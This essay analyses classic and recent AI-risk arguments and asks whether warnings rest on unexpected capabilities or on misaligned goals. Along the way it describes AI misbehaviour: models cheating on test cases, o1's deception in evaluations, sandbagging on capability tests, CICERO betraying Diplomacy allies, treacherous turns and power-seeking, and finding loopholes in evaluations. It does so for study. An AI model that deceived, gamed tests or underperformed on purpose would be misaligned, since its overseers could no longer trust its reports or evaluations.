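- Training might stop a system from cheating on puzzles by giving it the false belief that cheating doesn't work. When it learns the truth, it may start to cheat.
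- A constraint may sit outside the system's main goal. Barnett and Gillen imagine a chess program with a learned preference for keeping its bishops far apart. If it searches more moves ahead, the search can override the preference.
- A system may take its goal from what it reads, as a puzzle solver does. On a longer job, it might come across some text that looks like a puzzle description and adopt a new goal by mistake.
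- A system that runs a factory may come to value influence over its employees for its own sake, because influence always helped during training.

The cheating system's ranking of outcomes was wrong from the beginning, and better knowledge only revealed the error. The factory system is similar, since it always placed some value on influence and later found an easy way to get a lot of it. But the puzzle solver's goal did change. The chess program is harder to classify. Winning was its main aim throughout, yet anyone who inferred its goal from its moves would say that it had stopped valuing its bishops.

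Barnett and Gillen think one such failure is enough to make a system misaligned. That's true by their definition, which counts a system as misaligned if its goals or constraints differ from the intended ones. Thorstad's tea enthusiast would count too, so the further claim that these goals would be incompatible with human survival still needs the argument he asks for. Listing more ways a system could end up with unintended goals doesn't provide that argument. A constraint might also last better than the bishop rule if it referred to something the system keeps learning about, such as what customers would object to. Barnett and Gillen say they are fairly confident about most of their individual claims, but that their report probably contains mistakes, which could change its conclusions dramatically.

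### How errors change as models grow

The question is partly empirical, and Hägele and colleagues' work on inconsistent errors is among the most direct attempts to answer it. In one experiment that bears on Soares's claim, they trained models of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, systematic errors shrank much faster than random ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to act consistently over many steps.

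This is the reverse of a sharp left turn, but it is very weak evidence. Every training example showed exactly what the objective was, so there was little chance for a wrong goal to develop. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that the small models' systematic errors came from lack of ability, so calling them misaligned makes little sense.

Because the measure is the random share of a model's total error, it can also be higher for a better model. Suppose a small model has a systematic error of 0.30 and a random error of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.03. The random share rises from 25% to 60%, although the larger model has less of both kinds of error. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divided the random error by the number of answers and left the systematic error unchanged. Averaging four answers from the larger model would therefore lower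 its random share to about 27% without changing what the model wants.

Their results on size are also mixed. Hägele and colleagues themselves describe the relationship between intelligence and this kind of inconsistency as "inconsistent". The critical essay reports that for Google's Gemma 3 models, the random share fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In reply, the research team agreed with some of the criticism, including that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and fixes. The finding that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors has held up better than the findings about size.

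*Utility Engineering* (2025) seems to contradict this, reporting that language models form coherent value systems, which grow stronger with scale. Both findings can be true, because a model could have settled views about which outcomes are better and still give different answers to the same physics question on different days. If larger models do have more settled values, it makes more sense to speak of their goals, but those goals are not necessarily worse.

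People who work with recent models disagree about the overall trend. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives its author's intuition that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, across several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, says that most current language models are pretty well aligned. *Alignment is not solved* describes an uneven path, in which early models that relied heavily on reinforcement learning showed worrying signs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on test cases, and OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, but the essay considers the problem increasingly solvable.

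Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is more pessimistic, reporting sloppy work and overselling, mostly in Anthropic's models. It acknowledges that its author often gives models very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, which makes these problems more common and more visible. We would also expect this pattern if models misbehave most when they are hardest to oversee.

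These reports make it hard to believe that greater ability steadily makes goals worse. The early reinforcement-learning models fit Greenblatt's suspicion about that kind of training, but if later models are better aligned, the damage was not permanent. None of this tests Soares's prediction about a leap that he thinks hasn't happened yet, since he expects measures of alignment to improve before it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception by language models, concludes that current models have the abilities needed for strategic deception, but leaves open how common it will become as they improve.

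### Multiplier, cause and evidence

Unexpected capabilities can multiply the harm a bad goal would do, as they did with the billing model and as they would through Greenblatt's mechanisms of wider use and greater power. This justifies tighter limits on the system and more careful tests of its goal, but it does not undermine the sufficiency claim.

Growing ability can also change a system's goal, as it might in the puzzle solver. If that happens often, a company should treat its old tests of a system's goal as out of date after every upgrade. But that doesn't apply to every surprise. The engineer's discovery didn't change the billing model, so the company's tests of it from last month are as good as they ever were, though they may have missed the newly discovered options.

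Finally, a surprise can be evidence that the goal was already wrong. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is misaligned, and that misaligned models produce this kind of surprise twice as often as aligned ones. The surprise then raises the chance to about 18%. If the ability came from training on a wider range of text that also taught the model what customers want, the surprise could even be good news. An ability that appeared after months of training on closed complaints deserves more suspicion.

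The evidence of misalignment is much stronger if the developers had tested for the ability and found nothing. *From Hallucination to Scheming* describes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could on a test of its abilities. The engineer's colleagues may instead have written a poor test. But if a test is ten times as likely to miss the ability when the model is misaligned, a 10% probability of misalignment becomes about 53%, so she should find out why the test failed before deciding what the new ability means.

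## Where the classic statements place the surprise

Carlsmith's 2021 premises separate ability from objectives, but decades of earlier warnings set out their reasoning less neatly. To test whether an older warning depends on a claim about goals, we can remove its claims about what the machine wants and suppose instead that the machine ranks outcomes as its developers would. If the rest of the warning could be true of that machine without a catastrophe, the warning's conclusion depends on its claim about goals.

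The test doesn't show that the goal has to surprise anyone. That is a separate matter, and the classic authors differ on it.

### Warnings that rest on ability

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Turing adds that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". This claim is modest enough to hold even for a machine with exactly the goals we wanted.

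The mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Turing during the war, expected something more dramatic. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

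People who quote Good often drop this proviso, as an essay on Gizmodo points out. They also leave out his opening sentence, which claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated 1965) without the proviso about docility describes machines that do all the inventing, which is not yet a catastrophe. Good's argument relies on neither kind of surprise, since he expected the ability and named the goal as a condition. In 1959 he had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

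Good's reasoning does leave out one motive. A machine able to design a better one would do so only if it wanted to or obeyed an instruction to. He recognized this elsewhere, remarking in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Without the proviso, the danger seems to lie in the speed of improvement. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues open the abstract of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Good's intelligence explosion and describe their institute's aim as reducing "the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". The phrase attributes the catastrophe to the gain in ability and doesn't mention the AI's goals, although Yudkowsky is one of the writers who distinguish ability from goals most clearly.

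In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a warning about ability that he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and now the gorillas' future depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether people could keep their autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

The gorilla problem relies on an unstated claim about goals, although it seems to be about intelligence alone. Gorillas are in trouble because people want farmland and timber, and nobody shaped human wishes for the benefit of gorillas. If humans had ranked outcomes as gorillas would, gorillas would still depend on them but would have plenty of forest. The gap in intelligence therefore explains only the dependence. The rest of the warning comes from our knowledge of how humans have actually behaved, which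 reflects their goals.

If people value running their own affairs, the intended ranking includes that preference, and a system with that ranking would try to leave them in charge. This is a reply to the objection that dependence is already a catastrophe because people value that control.

### Goals that people specify

In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) calls the leap from ability to action the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning "leaps directly from capability to actuality" without considering motive. He finds the same mistake in pessimists, who argue that we shouldn't build AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in optimists, who argue that we should build it because it could save millions of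 lives. Both omit the claim that the AI would decide to do these things.

He also points out the fallacy to defend safety research. People often told him that a reliably friendly AI was impossible, since a powerful system could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replies that being able to do this doesn't give the system a motive to do it. He wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

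Yudkowsky sees an obvious path to catastrophe in the "mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly", which is a goal surprise. He writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, as long as you know that you don't know. This comes closer to the necessity claim than any other classic statement, though he presents the mistaken belief as only one path to disaster.

He also describes a path that starts with underestimating a system's ability. Someone builds a "button" and doesn't care enough about what it does, because they don't think it is powerful enough to hurt them. Here the capability surprise explains why nobody checked the goal. If the system happened to have the intended ranking, pressing the button would do no harm.

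The chapter also contains an early version of Arbital's smile-producing AI. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that developers use what was learned as the machines' basic source of motivation. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept a tiny molecular picture of a smiling face, in which case a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with such pictures. He compared this to a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about an army network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed every test on photographs it hadn't seen, then failed in the field, because all the pictures of tanks were taken on cloudy days.

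He calls this a technical failure, meaning that the system doesn't work the way its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to make the wrong thing. His example is a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism, believing that communism will make people happy. This programmer knows what the system aims at and may know what it can do, but is wrong about what communism leads to. Such a disaster requires only a mistake about the world, not a surprise about the system's capabilities or, in the narrow sense, its goals. If "goal" means the system's full ranking of outcomes, though, the programmer has also misjudged how that ranking compares with what people want.

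Yudkowsky thinks AI ability might grow very suddenly. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by steadily stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction died out while each neutron led to less than one new neutron on average, and sustained itself once that number reached one. Enrico Fermi had calculated beforehand that this would happen between layers 56 and 57, so the sudden change did not surprise him. Similarly, a leap in AI ability would be a capability surprise only if nobody had predicted it with a similar calculation. Yudkowsky himself uses the comparison to argue that we can't count on much warning, so work on AI's goals has to start early.

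Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligent machines. The first such system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. It "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals" (the orthogonality thesis), and it would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit (instrumental convergence). Without the claim about final goals, the argument describes a very powerful system that gathers resources for whatever it values. If the system ranked outcomes as intended, it would gather them for us, and only as far as we would approve.

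Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, similarly reduce the argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and people couldn't control it, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They note that the argument seems to need the second premise, because an ethical superintelligence would pose no existential risk.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a surprise of either kind. A team could know that its system had a crude goal and switch it on anyway. But he also has to explain why sensible people would let such a system run, and for this he uses the treacherous turn, in which they discover the system's real goal too late. His closing pages blur the distinction by comparing us, facing an intelligence explosion, to "small children playing with a bomb". A bomb has no goals, so the image suits misuse and accident better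 than it suits the book's argument.

Müller and Cannon think the argument also fails because its premises use the word "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise requires general intelligence, like ours but greater. The second requires only skill at finding means to a given end. A being with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. A chess program, which has only instrumental intelligence, represents nothing beyond the board. They accept that a merely instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't see how it could threaten humanity's survival.

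Bales and colleagues argue that the case for risk requires only "supercapability", meaning great skill at various tasks that help in gaining power, and not a unified notion of general intelligence. A system could be good at persuasion, finance and weapons design without ever questioning its goals. Müller and Cannon could reply that a system cannot outwit people without understanding how they think about right and wrong. But, as Thorstad accepts, a system might understand this and not be moved by it. Whether it would be moved depends, again, on its goals.

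Russell's second warning is what he calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and found that this included his food. Russell says the standard way to build AI invites the same mistake, because "we feed objectives into them, and off they go". His example is the one Thorstad put to GPT-4o, in which a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials at once.

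Without the faulty objective, the system in the cancer example is just an excellent medical researcher. Midas and the doctors could both have stated the goal word for word, so only the system's ranking of the outcomes their words allowed would surprise them. Russell's remedy also concerns goals. He wants machines to start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. This would not change how capable they are.

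### Goals that training produces

Russell's phrase about feeding in objectives fits a program whose designers write down its goal. It fits a neural network less well, because developers choose a score for training and then have to find out what the network has learned. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe what could go wrong between choosing the score and what the network learns. They use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

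Hubinger and colleagues ask how such a system's objective will "differ from the loss function it was trained under", which is the score that training is meant to reduce. Midas made his mistake in the wish itself, but here the developers could choose a perfect loss function and still end up with a system that aims at something else, as later happened in CoinRun.

Hubinger and colleagues also ask when trained systems will be optimizers at all, "including when they should not be". This is a capability surprise, because developers who wanted a system that recognises patterns may get one that makes plans. If the unexpected planner aims at exactly what its training scored, nothing terrible follows unless the score was wrong, which is the Midas problem again. The new danger they describe therefore requires the learned objective to differ from the trained one. They treat planning and objectives as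 separate questions, so their account covers surprises about capabilities as well as surprises about goals.

### What the classic authors were answering

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it makes more sense as an answer to a once common belief than as a prediction. Many people believed that a smarter machine would be good by default, because it would be smart enough to work out what is right, or what we meant. The possibility of an intelligent machine that isn't good is enough to refute the claim that such a machine must be good. Instrumental convergence answered a related belief, that a machine would hurt us only if it hated us or someone had programmed it to kill. In an online discussion of these arguments, one participant remembered thoughtful people who held both beliefs. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had at first dismissed the need for alignment research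 because he thought any mind clever enough to discover moral truths would act on them.

Yudkowsky gave the economist Caplan a list of premises and challenged him to deny them. Caplan (2016) immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The list has separate items for goals and for rapid gains in capability, so a sceptic can accept one and reject the other.

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts this part too, although he became one of the most careful critics of the classic arguments. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he disagrees with newspaper articles that assume a machine smart enough to turn everything into paperclips would know that we didn't want that. He objects to the next step, which infers what real systems will do from what most possible systems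 would do. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he says, yet engineers reliably build planes with the windows closed.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly complained that people had jumped from "other people are wrong" to "arguments for AI risk are right". A defender answered with the example of a loaded die with many symbols. You first think that only one symbol brings bad luck, then learn that all but one do. You should now expect bad luck, even though you don't know which way the die is loaded. Ngo replied that the process of building something picks out a small part of what is possible.

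The defender is right about someone who knows only how many of the die's symbols are bad. But we know something about how developers load this die, and the more we learn about training, the less that number matters. What we learn could make us more worried or less.

### Ability first, goals afterwards

Removing goals from the classic arguments shows that the arguments need them. Garfinkel instead questions what the same arguments assume about ability. He thinks many of them rely on a scenario he calls, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase, the "brain in a box". In this scenario, AI systems do narrow jobs for years without changing the world much. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system about as clever as a person in most respects, and soon afterwards one that is far cleverer.

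Garfinkel finds it more natural to imagine AI systems taking on more tasks each year and gradually becoming more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can do, the world would already be full of systems that are better than people at most things. If those systems tended to have bad goals, people should have noticed smaller failures by then.

In the classic arguments, then, a sudden jump in capabilities helps make a wrong goal come as a surprise. Without the jump, the goal may be just as wrong, but developers get more chances to notice. Garfinkel doesn't claim that this settles the matter. People saw climate change coming and still haven't dealt with it properly, and a system that hides its goal might not produce the small failures that would warn developers. He also admits that some readers thought he gave the arguments for a jump too little weight just because nobody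 had written them up in detail.

His other main objection concerns the order in which developers build things. He thinks the classic authors assumed not only the orthogonality thesis but also what he calls the **process orthogonality thesis**, that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes. On this view, capabilities advance on their own, and researchers have to work out how to install the right goals before those capabilities become dangerous. Garfinkel's example is a question Yudkowsky often posed, how to get a superintelligent system to move a strawberry onto a plate without blowing up the world. The question assumes that the superintelligence already exists before it is given a task.

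Garfinkel points out that most technology doesn't develop this way. A thermostat contains a metal strip that expands with heat and cuts off the current. That strip both makes the thermostat act as though it wants a steady temperature and enables it to keep one. A reinforcement learning agent starts out behaving more or less at random, with no real goal, and the same feedback gradually gives it both a goal and the skill to pursue it.

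He also told Lempel and colleagues about a robot that learns to clean a house. If its developers reward it for getting rid of dust, it may throw out dusty valuables or rip open the sofa to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, as Carlsmith also noticed. Until the developers find a better way to teach it what they want, they have a bad cleaner rather than a capable one with a bad goal. The arrival of useful systems therefore depends on progress on goals, which makes the deadline for that work less urgent.

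One questioner objected that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, owed most of its progress to general advances in computing, and that its way of evaluating positions was added later. Garfinkel agreed that a system's capabilities can be separated from its goals to some extent. Putting a minus sign in the right place might turn Deep Blue into a program that tries to lose, and it might still be fairly good at losing, though probably not as good as it had been at winning.

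Ngo made the thesis more precise by applying it to one development process at a time. It holds for a given process if two conditions are met:

1. The process contains two subprocesses, possibly running at the same time, one that builds intelligence into the system and one that builds in goals.
2. The first could greatly change how intelligent the system is, and the second could greatly change which goals it has, without either much affecting how well the other works.

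A simple search program meets both conditions. If you reverse the scores it gives to outcomes, it becomes as good at losing as it was at winning. Deep Blue doesn't really meet them, because its designers built in many rules of thumb that are useful only for winning at chess. Ngo thinks the thesis is even less plausible for ordinary machine learning, since a system that trains only on a very simple task will never acquire complex skills, whatever else its developers do.

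But he also describes a process for which the thesis might be mostly true. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its abilities, and then shape its goals with a smaller amount of feedback. Companies build today's language models in roughly this way, so the assumption Garfinkel criticised may suit them better than it suits his cleaning robot. Ngo leaves open how much the first stage already shapes a model's goals. He adds that we shouldn't necessarily feel reassured if the thesis is false, because the most effective ways of building intelligence might tend to produce dangerous goals.

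Hubinger agreed with Ngo that a strong version of the thesis is wrong, because a system has to learn some goal that produces good behaviour in training. He still thought it very possible for capabilities to progress faster than alignment, as in Mikulik's two-dimensional picture of robustness. If that couldn't happen, he pointed out, much of the reason to expect trouble from learned objectives would disappear. Ngo accepted that some changes to a system mainly affect its abilities and others mainly its goals, but thought this distinction fails on closer inspection, for example when you consider what a system has to practise to become generally intelligent.

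Garfinkel had already conceded a similar point, that there could be an "unhappy valley" in which developers know enough about alignment to make a system look as if it is doing the job, but not enough to make it do the job properly. He thinks this is more likely for a system that plans cities than for one that cleans houses, because a flaw in a city plan is much harder to spot than a torn-up sofa.

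If training built an AI's abilities and goals separately, we would learn almost nothing about its goals from discovering an unexpected ability. If the same training shaped both, the developers should re-examine the goals, though they could find good news or bad, as with the billing model.

The table gives the results for the five classic statements. The last column is Garfinkel's question.

| Statement | What is left without its claims about goals | Surprise it relies on | Does it run ability and goals together? | Does it need a sudden jump in ability? |
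|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines do all the inventing | Neither; docility is a stated condition | No, but it assumes that a machine able to design a better one will do so | Yes, the explosion is its main claim |
| Yudkowsky | People build something powerful without checking it | Mainly about the goal; a surprise about ability can explain why nobody checked | No, it names this as a fallacy | No, but a jump would leave less time |
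| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | One system may dominate the world | Neither strictly; the treacherous turn adds one about the goal | Only in the image of children with a bomb | Largely, since one system has to get far ahead |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | People depend on machines cleverer than they are | About the goal, in the sense of how the system ranks outcomes | Yes in the gorilla problem, no in the King Midas problem | No |
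| Hubinger and colleagues | A system makes plans when nobody meant it to | About the goal that the system learned | No, it asks about each separately | No |

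## Where statements since 2021 place the surprise

Bostrom, Good and the other classic authors wrote about machines that did not exist yet, so no machine had surprised them. Recent authors can study large language models, and many list unexpected abilities as a danger. The test from the previous section, whether a warning still holds for a system with the intended ranking, also applies to their texts.

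### Unexpected abilities in lists of hazards

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes eight hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe. The one about surprise, "emergent functionality", covers both unexpected capabilities and unexpected goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a loss of control becomes more likely "when new capabilities or goals spontaneously emerge".

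Their appendix separates the two, beginning with abilities that a system's designers did not anticipate. Designers may discover such an ability only after release, and if it is hazardous, the effect may be irreversible. Suppose a chatbot has exactly the goals its developers intended but turns out to be able to find security holes in hospital software. A criminal could still use it to shut down a hospital, or the chatbot could crash the software while trying to repair it. The first would be misuse and the second an accident, and both could be very bad.

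The appendix then discusses new objectives. A system may break a difficult goal into smaller ones that don't quite add up to the original. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to a company that creates specialised departments, one of which captures power and steers the company away from its original aims. This worry would not arise if every department had exactly the same aims as the company, so this part of the entry depends on a difference in goals.

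Deception and power-seeking have their own entries. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that future systems might deceive people "not out of malice" but because deception helps them achieve their goals. They mention Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only during tests. They also say that systems that acquire a lot of power can become especially dangerous if they are not aligned with human values. The reason to expect such misalignment is in another entry, on proxies such as clicks or watch time, which a strong enough system might pursue to a catastrophic extreme.

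So the case for catastrophe from misalignment is spread over several entries, and the entry on emergent functionality mainly explains why nobody would see the danger coming. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognize that abilities alone support a different worry, that rogue actors could do great harm with AI "even if AI alignment is solved". They come closest to merging the two worries when they remark that, on one view, inventing machines more powerful than us is "playing with fire", which compares AI to something that, like Bostrom's bomb, has no goals.

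They also adapt an equation from engineering, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Alignment research makes the model itself less hazardous, while monitoring, which includes looking for hidden abilities, reduces people's exposure to hazards. An ability that nobody knows about therefore leaves people more exposed, but it is weak evidence of how the model is inclined to behave.

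*Dangerous Capabilities*, from a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, has a passage headed "Power alone without bad intentions is dangerous". It asks the reader to imagine a child Superman who doesn't know his own strength and might break a friend's hand by shaking it. Nobody could discover this danger by analysing his brain. The passage concludes that a model might still do harm even if researchers could fully interpret it and remove any deception or power-seeking.

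The conclusion is correct, but it is about accidents. The child wants to greet his friend and misjudges his grip, so telling him how strong he is would solve the problem. A child who wanted to hurt his friend would become more dangerous if he knew his own strength. An accident could also be too large for anyone to learn from, as it would be if the first handshake flattened a city. That would be a catastrophe without misalignment, so the passage is a reason to take powerful systems seriously, but not a reason to expect them to turn against us.

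The rest of the chapter separates capabilities from goals even less clearly. It treats deception and power-seeking as capabilities, alongside situational awareness and the ability to copy oneself to other computers. But CeSIA defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs, and focuses on cases where a system produces them because it is optimising for something other than truth. That describes what a system tends to do, so the "capability" already includes a goal.

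CeSIA's own example is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and meant to be "largely honest and helpful" to other players. In one game, CICERO was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England there, and told Germany once England believed the promise. Meta had built CICERO to negotiate, so its skill at writing persuasive messages was not very surprising. The surprise was that it chose to send a deceptive one, which is closer to a goal surprise.

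CeSIA asks the reader to assume that people have formulated the AI's goals well enough, and says that researchers have still observed a tendency to seek power. This makes the danger seem independent of any fault in the goals. But CeSIA relies on a result by Turner and colleagues that is a theorem about optimal policies, not an observation of trained systems. Also, a goal that includes respect for people's control would count against taking power from them.

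A charitable reading answers most of this criticism. The chapter follows one that sets out the case for misalignment, and its passage on deception says that an AI is more likely to subvert human control if its internal goals "are not aligned with humans". CeSIA also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that we would have basically no ability to stop a powerful model "if such a model wanted to wreak havoc". That condition is a premise about the model's goals, which a reader who skipped the earlier chapter could easily miss.

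### What a system can do and what it is inclined to do

Other authors deliberately keep the two questions separate. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from several AI companies and universities, recommends two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could do things such as mount a cyberattack, and alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm, which the paper calls its propensity. The paper also lists deception as a dangerous capability, but by this it means skill at deceiving, which a good stage actor also has.

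They also offer a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A model can therefore meet this standard without any finding that it is misaligned.

The MIT AI Risk Repository (2024), a database that sorts risks from dozens of published frameworks, has separate entries for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values (7.1) and AI possessing dangerous capabilities (7.2). The description of 7.2 attributes the possible harm to malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures, which correspond closely to misuse, misalignment and accident. A takeover by a misaligned system would involve both risks, but counting everything filed under 7.2 as a warning about misalignment would overstate how many authors had given one.

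Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort harms by source into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from the way many people and systems interact, with no single one at fault. Bob's decision to buy a strategy system, which Grace found hard to label, fits best in this category. The scheme has no separate category for unexpected abilities because they can contribute to all four kinds of harm. For example, a new ability to forge signatures could lead to harm through a fraudster, a misaligned system or a confused office assistant.

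The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Its 2025 edition rightly states that, for systems to cause this through their own behaviour, they must both have abilities that undermine control and use them. The February 2026 edition classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and judges that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas.

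That judgement does not mean that loss of control is only a matter of time, because missing abilities are not the only thing preventing it. The progress report probably concentrates on them because they are the easiest part for researchers to measure. The 2026 edition also notes that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations. These skills make both other abilities and goals harder to measure.

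### Safety frameworks with capability thresholds

AI companies have written rules like Shevlane and colleagues' into their own policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used similar thresholds in 2025.

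These policies require a company to act on what a model can do before it knows anything bad about the model's goals. This is consistent with the sufficiency claim, because a company can have good reason to act without having learned anything new about those goals. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has a dangerous goal, and has no test that could lower that figure. While the model can do at most £1 million of damage, the expected loss is £20,000, so a £5 million safeguard isn't worth buying. If the company then discovers that the model can break into banks and could do £10 billion of damage, the expected loss rises to £200 million and the safeguard is worth buying, even though the chance of a dangerous goal is still 2%.

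This reasoning works when the company can't rule out a bad goal, it can measure abilities more reliably than goals, and the safeguard would help whatever the goal turns out to be. Keeping a model off the open internet meets the last condition, but filtering out customers' dangerous requests does not, because the filter does nothing about a model that starts the attack itself.

People misread a threshold when they treat crossing it as a finding about goals. Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to misread because it includes thresholds for "instrumental reasoning" in its treatment of misalignment. A model reaches the lowest one when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further precautions, the company can't rule out that it will undermine human control. A headline could truthfully report that the model had crossed a misalignment threshold, and most readers would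 take this to mean that DeepMind had caught it misbehaving, even though the company would only be saying what it couldn't rule out.

Anthropic's 2025 policy handled the connection between new abilities and misalignment better. If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the most relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. The new ability required the company to look for a bad goal but didn't count as evidence of one.

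A model below every threshold may still be unsafe. It may have a bad goal that it can't do much with, like the billing model before it could tell who was at home. A model that deliberately underperforms on capability tests will also stay under the threshold, so a framework based only on abilities still relies on an assumption about goals, at least for models able to recognise a test.

### A book about wrong goals and a letter about speed

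In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares place the problem in the AI's goals. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. In their account, developers don't get the goals they train for because they grow modern AI systems instead of designing them by hand. The system ends up wanting something strange that few people would have guessed, and it is capable enough to get it.

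If the system has the intended ranking, the book's argument fails, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. They expect a surprise about the goal only in the sense that they are confident it will be wrong but don't claim to know what it will be. Ability matters to the argument because it removes the chance to correct the mistake. Critics such as Thorstad have to dispute the claim that training will produce a goal bad enough to kill everyone. Pointing out that ability isn't motive doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, since Yudkowsky was making that point in 2006.

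The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), by contrast, warns that if AI research is automated, AI's abilities might grow too fast for people to "understand or control the resulting systems". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it when thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They say their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work.

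The surprise here is about speed, and the signatories don't mention what goals the systems might have. The word "control" doesn't imply misaligned goals, since people also lose control of cars. Even if every future system had the intended goals, most of the letter's case would hold, because governments would still need time to write laws, fix insecure software and decide who should have access to such systems. The request is reasonable with or without a claim about misalignment, so the signatories haven't confused surprising speed with misalignment. But the letter's text is not an argument that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe.

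People on both sides say the vagueness was deliberate. Fortune (2026) called the language "notably careful and slightly vague". thezvi praises the letter for not spelling out the full existential threat, because this let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Soares, in a criticism that thezvi reprints, complains that the phrase "emerging risks" can be read in two ways. He suspects that the public will think of models that sometimes break out of a secure environment, while the signatories have in mind systems that could replace humanity.

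Some signatories gave their own reasons, and these do distinguish abilities from goals. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that new models every couple of weeks will "significantly increase the consequences of model misuse and misalignment", which treats misuse and misalignment as separate problems that greater ability makes worse. A Google DeepMind employee who signs as Xerxes worried directly about goals, writing that we can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, a comparison that concerns only speed.

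The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down development later, and thezvi stresses that this is "not a call to change the pace of development now". Some readers took the letter to demand more. Deseret News (2026), for example, summarised the request as slowing down development until people can be sure they can control the models.

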